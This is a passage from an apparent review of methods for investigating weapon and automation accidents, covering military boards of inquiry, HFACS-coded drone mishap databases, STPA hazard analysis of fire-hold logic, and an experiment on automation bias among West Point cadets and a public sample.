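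Chomanski adds that effective accountability could make people too cautious. He compares commanders to drug regulators, who get blamed for approving a dangerous drug but seldom for delaying a useful one. In the early 1980s, an American review team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, although reviews then averaged more than two and a half years. A supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. An inquiry system for weapons should therefore also examine failures to fire, as the Navy did after the attack on the Stark.

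A requirement can address the conflict of interest without presuming that anyone is guilty:

> Within 180 days of a wrongful engagement, an official outside the chain of command involved shall report which firing, training and design decisions the inquiry examined, who explained each one, and what consequences followed. If there were no consequences, the official shall state why.

An auditor can check whether the report exists and covers each decision. It would be harder to check whether the reasons are good ones.

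### Using boards' records as data

In 2006, British defence analysts used military inquiries to compare ten friendly-fire incidents from 1991 to 2003. They chose the incidents with the most detailed and reliable records, usually a board of inquiry report. They built a timeline for each incident and sorted the contributing factors into 12 categories. The largest category was communications and information, with 42 of the 200 entries, followed by command and control and by procedures, with 27 each. Equipment and technology had only five, and the analysts concluded that the common causes were often not technological.

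Design may matter more than that conclusion suggests, because the analysts put "information presentation" under communications, so a confusing display could count as a communication failure. Near Basra, a British tank fired on another and killed two of its crew. The board found that the firing tank's map orientation, gun position indicator and laser range finder were inaccurate, and that accurate plotting would have shown the target on the friendly side of a canal. In a summary table, the analysts listed this accident under procedures, planning, command and the passing of information, but not under equipment. This may be fair if the crew had set the instruments up wrongly, but a designer would still want to know whether the tank could have warned them of the errors.

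The records were limited too, because each board chose its own method and Britain had no agreed scheme for classifying causes. A missing factor might mean only that nobody had looked for it. The analysts also acknowledged that their sorting was subjective and their sample small. Because they counted factors, an incident with a longer report could influence the totals more. Counting how many of the ten incidents contained each factor would reduce this problem.

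Civil aviation accidents are easier to compare. Investigators must send ICAO a data report that codes the type of event, the phase of flight and other details in a standard format, according to IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance*.

### What a reviewer can add to a board's work

A board can question witnesses within days, examine wreckage and read classified logs. Its findings can also lead directly to discipline or new orders. A reviewer working from public documents can do none of this, and cannot answer questions the board never asked by comparing cases.

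A board usually investigates one accident within a limited remit, while a reviewer can compare accidents across countries and decades, follow causes to a contractor outside a commander's authority, and include operations that went well. In Kunduz, hospital staff contacted the US military during the attack, but the attack did not stop immediately. In Belgrade, an intelligence officer's doubts did not stop the bombing of the embassy, and on the Gettysburg, calls to cease fire went unheeded. Each inquiry could treat this as a local failure of communication, but together the cases support a general requirement for a tested way to get an urgent warning to someone who can stop an attack. They can't show how often such warnings already work, because a strike stopped in time seldom leads to a public inquiry.

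Boards could help by asking a few standard questions, such as who chose the relevant settings, what alternatives they considered, and whether anyone had reported the problem before. They could also investigate coalition accidents jointly. Australia's rules, as Dickinson describes them, allow a combined board with another country's forces. A joint British and American board might have been able to ask the Patriot's designers about the Tornado shootdown, which the British board had no authority to do.

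## Accident databases, hazard analysis and experiments

Inquiries and case studies start from accidents that someone thought worth investigating in depth. Researchers can also study weapon failures without relying on a few well-known cases. They can use a database of hundreds of mishaps to find out how common a known type of failure is. They can also use hazard analysis to identify failures that haven't happened yet, and experiments to test whether changing one thing about a system changes what its operators do.

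### Databases of coded mishaps

Analysts count causes across many accidents by sorting every report with the same set of categories. Many use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Shappell and Wiegmann developed in 1997 for military aviation accidents. The version in *Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* has 18 categories, and analysts can test which categories tend to occur together.

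Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable (2006), in *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations*, used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) to code 221 US military drone mishaps over ten years. Human factors contributed to about 60% of them. Slips in routine actions were more common in the Air Force, and rule-breaking was more common in the Army. Four or five case studies could hardly reveal this difference, which matters to engineers because a display that helps crews catch slips will do little to stop crews from ignoring a rule.

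Counts like these depend on what people report. Suppose 100 mishaps come from engine failures and another 100 from crews mistaking which mode the drone is in. A wrecked drone is hard to hide, so units report 90 of the engine failures. Most of the mode errors end harmlessly, so units report only 30. Engine failures would then account for 75% of the mishaps in the database, although their true share is 50%.

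Accident counts can also mislead without exposure data, which record how much each system was used. A drone with 4 mishaps in 8,000 flight hours has a rate of 50 per 100,000 hours, five times the rate of a drone with 12 mishaps in 120,000 hours. The best measure of exposure for a weapon's targeting errors is the number of tracks its crews had to judge, but outsiders can seldom obtain that number.

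Coding accident reports into categories discards details that designers need, such as what was on an operator's screen and how many seconds the operator had. *Exploring the Underlying Causes of Chinese Eastern Star, Korean Sewol, and Thai Phoenix Ferry Accidents* warns that the choice of categories also affects the findings. Drone databases are also of limited use here because most drone mishaps are crashes that involve no decision to fire. A reviewer can recover some of the detail by reading ten reports from the largest category in full.

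Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, compiled a much smaller collection of workplace robot accidents. They used its 42 entries to design simulated accidents for testing software that divides responsibility among people and machines.

| Pattern | Entries |
|---|---|
| One wrong command | 11 |
| Someone omitted a required safeguard | 11 |
| A machine started unexpectedly during maintenance | 7 |
| A protection was defeated, or another event overtook a command | 6 |
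| Several failures combined | 6 |
| An error passed down a chain of commands | 1 |

These counts are not accident rates, because one entry is a published analysis of 41 deaths and others are lists of accident types. Unexpected start-ups come third in the table but were the most common fatal pattern in the analysis of deaths. Errors passed down a chain appear only once, but orders to fire a weapon often pass through several people, so factory accidents are a poor guide to how often this happens in armed forces. The collection contains no accident in which two commands were each enough on its own to cause the harm. Du and Chen simulated that pattern because it is a known problem in legal theory.

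Du and Chen's simulations also suggest caution about using language models to code reports. They gave an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. It assigned blame every time, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should include some known no-fault accidents as a check. In another test, Du and Chen kept the causes of each accident the same and changed only the rules people were supposed to follow, which changed who was culpable in 69.8% of cases. A database that codes "violations" should therefore record which rule was in force.

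### Hazard analysis before use

STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses the same model of accidents as CAST, but analysts apply it to a design before anything has gone wrong. *A New Approach to Hazard Analysis for Rotorcraft* (Abrecht, Arterburn and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates it on the cockpit warnings of a US Army Black Hawk. The same steps work for an air-defence weapon that fires automatically while a supervisor watches.

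1. **List the losses to prevent.** Here these are the deaths of people in friendly or civilian aircraft, and the deaths of troops whom the weapon fails to protect. The definition of a loss is broad enough to include an engagement that nobody can explain, so accountability can be on the list from the start.
2. **Identify the hazards and turn them into constraints.** A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. One hazard is that the weapon is free to fire into airspace where a friendly aircraft is flying. The constraint is that it must not fire into airspace that an officer has reserved for friendly aircraft.
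3. **Draw the control structure.** A commander gives orders to the supervisor, who controls the weapon's computer, which controls the launcher. Radar tracks, the current mode and the orders in force go back the other way.
4. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each command and asks how giving it, or failing to give it, could be dangerous. The table below does this for an order to hold fire in one sector.
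5. **Work out the causal scenarios.** The analyst asks why each unsafe action might happen, including what the person or computer might wrongly believe.

| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | A friendly aircraft enters the sector and the weapon is still free to fire |
| Someone gives it at the wrong time | A missile is approaching through the sector |
| It comes too late | The interceptor is already too close to its target to be diverted |
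| It ends too soon | The weapon becomes free to fire while a friendly aircraft is still there |
| It lasts too long | The aircraft has landed, and the weapon ignores a real attacker |

Consider how a hold could end too soon. Two officers order holds on the same sector, one to protect a helicopter and the other a returning drone. The software stores "hold" as a single on/off setting. When the helicopter lands, the first officer releases his hold, and the weapon is free to shoot down the drone. Both officers followed the rules and no component failed, so an analyst who considered only broken parts would miss this danger. It leads to a requirement:

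> The system shall store each hold separately, with its area and the name of the person who ordered it. The weapon shall not fire into an area while any hold covers it, unless a named commander overrides the hold in self-defence. The system shall log every hold, release and override. When a hold has lasted ten minutes, the display shall remind the person who ordered it.

Testers could create 500 sets of overlapping holds, release them in random order and simulate a target in each area still under a hold. The weapon would fail the test if it launched without an override. Testers should also time the override during a simulated missile attack, because the people the weapon is defending could die if a hold takes too long to lift.

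None of the accidents in the earlier comparisons involved overlapping holds. By contrast, the USS Gettysburg accident led to a requirement to show crews whether their IFF equipment is working. A reviewer who proposes that requirement can point to a real shootdown and a log of how often the equipment failed. An analyst who proposes separate holds can't say how likely the danger is, and perhaps no weapon stores holds as a single setting. But engineers can check the design for this problem and fix it with little work before they write the software. A full STPA may produce hundreds of such scenarios, and accident records can help engineers decide which to address first.

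Abrecht and colleagues compared their results with a separate analysis of the same helicopter by traditional methods. They report that STPA found all the same causes and others, including design flaws and human behaviour. This is encouraging, but Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, co-wrote the paper, and a longer list of causes is not necessarily more useful. A stronger test would give the original design documents for an older weapon to analysts who don't know about its accident, and see whether they identify what later went wrong.

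STPA also depends on how well analysts understand the people in the system. Montes (2016), in *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing*, applied it to a US Air Force product test, concluded that analysts needed more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and extended the method to provide it. Such guidance matters a great deal for a weapon whose main safeguard is a supervisor.

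Someone outside the team should also look for what the analysis has missed. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety-argument templates for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. They recommend writing down "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim, and then answering them. One defeater for the analysis above is that the control structure leaves out allied units. If an allied officer can also release holds, the analysts have to add that officer and repeat the later steps.

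### Analysing human-machine teams early

A more recent paper, *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025), proposes a design-stage method specifically for AI that advises people. Engineers draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side and mark each point where one passes information to the other. At each point, they ask whether the person might misuse or ignore the information. They also ask about the machine's output, such as whether it is biased, whether a small change in the input can change it completely, and how the machine behaves at the edge of the conditions it was designed for. They then trace the causes and effects of each possible failure.

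Their example is an imaginary AI that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If the recommendation keeps changing, the controllers may start to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it. A weapon could have the same problem if a track's label flickered between "aircraft" and "missile". Engineers could have the system apply the missile label when its confidence rises above 70% and remove it only when confidence falls below 50%. That would steady the display, but it could also leave a harmless aircraft labeled as a missile for longer, so testers should measure both effects.

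The paper illustrates the method but doesn't test whether engineers who use it find more failures than those who don't. The method also isn't wholly independent of past events. The example was inspired by an incident in December 2023, in which an aircraft declared a fuel emergency and a busy controller missed a chance to land it sooner.

### An experiment on following AI advice

Accident investigators can't rerun an engagement with a different display to see what the crew would have done, but experimenters can come close. Kahn and colleagues asked people to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shapes of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, each person had ten timed rounds with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they received advice after answering and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether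 the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

Of the 529 West Point cadets invited, 236 took part in May 2025. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey of nine countries. The main results come from the easier rounds, in which people could see all the features they needed.

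| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages for wrong advice understate how common automation bias was, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI's advice was wrong, the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

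The figures for algorithm aversion are probably far too high. The cadets were counted as rejecting correct advice in 229 of 516 rounds, or 44.4%. The advice should have been correct in only about 258 rounds, so they would have rejected 89% of the correct advice. But with two possible answers, even someone guessing would agree with correct advice half the time, and the cadets had scored 77% in practice. Kahn and colleagues defined following advice as switching to it, so they seem to have counted cadets who were already right and kept their answer as rejecting the advice. A designer should not use the 44.4% to argue that operators need encouragement to trust the machine.

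The clearest evidence about causes concerns how the adviser was described. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers called the adviser extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they said it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, and the description alone changed what the cadets did. This supports a requirement that a weapon's display may describe a recogniser as tested only in conditions where it has passed a test. An accident report could show that a crew trusted a system, but not whether they would have trusted it less under a different description.

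The difference between cadets and the public is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets came from one country and took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. The public scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce, and people who can't do a task have good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but could not adjust for other differences, such as how hard each group tried. The result is consistent with military training reducing automation bias, but doesn't show that it does.

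The survey's respondents also faced none of the fatigue, danger or crew disagreements of combat. The AI was wrong about half the time, whereas a weapon's recogniser might be right on thousands of tracks before its first serious mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varied. The experiment also couldn't test whether people miss an attack because the machine gives no warning.

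Trials with real crews in a simulator would be more realistic, but they require many simulated engagements. Suppose designers expect a new display to halve the rate of an error that crews make 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect, they need about 200 independent trials with the display and 200 without it. If crews make the error only 2% of the time, they need about 2,300 of each. Experiments therefore work best when errors are common, or when testers can make the situation difficult enough to produce them often.

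### The approaches compared

The costs in this table are rough judgements, because they depend heavily on how much access the analysts have.

| Approach | Input | Output | Exposure to hindsight | Cost | Can it find failures that have not happened? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-case analysis | Records of several accidents, and ideally some successes | Requirements for future weapons | High | Moderate | Only new forms of a known mechanism |
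| Systems analysis of one accident | Detailed records of one accident | An explanation of what each person believed and why | High, though CAST asks what each person knew | Moderate to high | Some, in the same organisation |
| Official inquiry | Witnesses, wreckage and classified logs | Findings and recommendations | High | High | Rarely |
| Accident database | Many short, coded reports | How common known causes are | Moderate, because coders know the outcomes but use fixed categories | Low once the reports exist | No |
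| Hazard analysis (STPA) | A design and a diagram of who controls what | Constraints and requirements | Low, though analysts remember famous accidents | Moderate to high | Yes, but not how likely they are |
| Experiment | A task, participants and random assignment | The effect of one change on behaviour | Low if researchers choose the measures beforehand | Low for a survey, high for crews in a simulator | Yes, if the test recreates the conditions that cause them |
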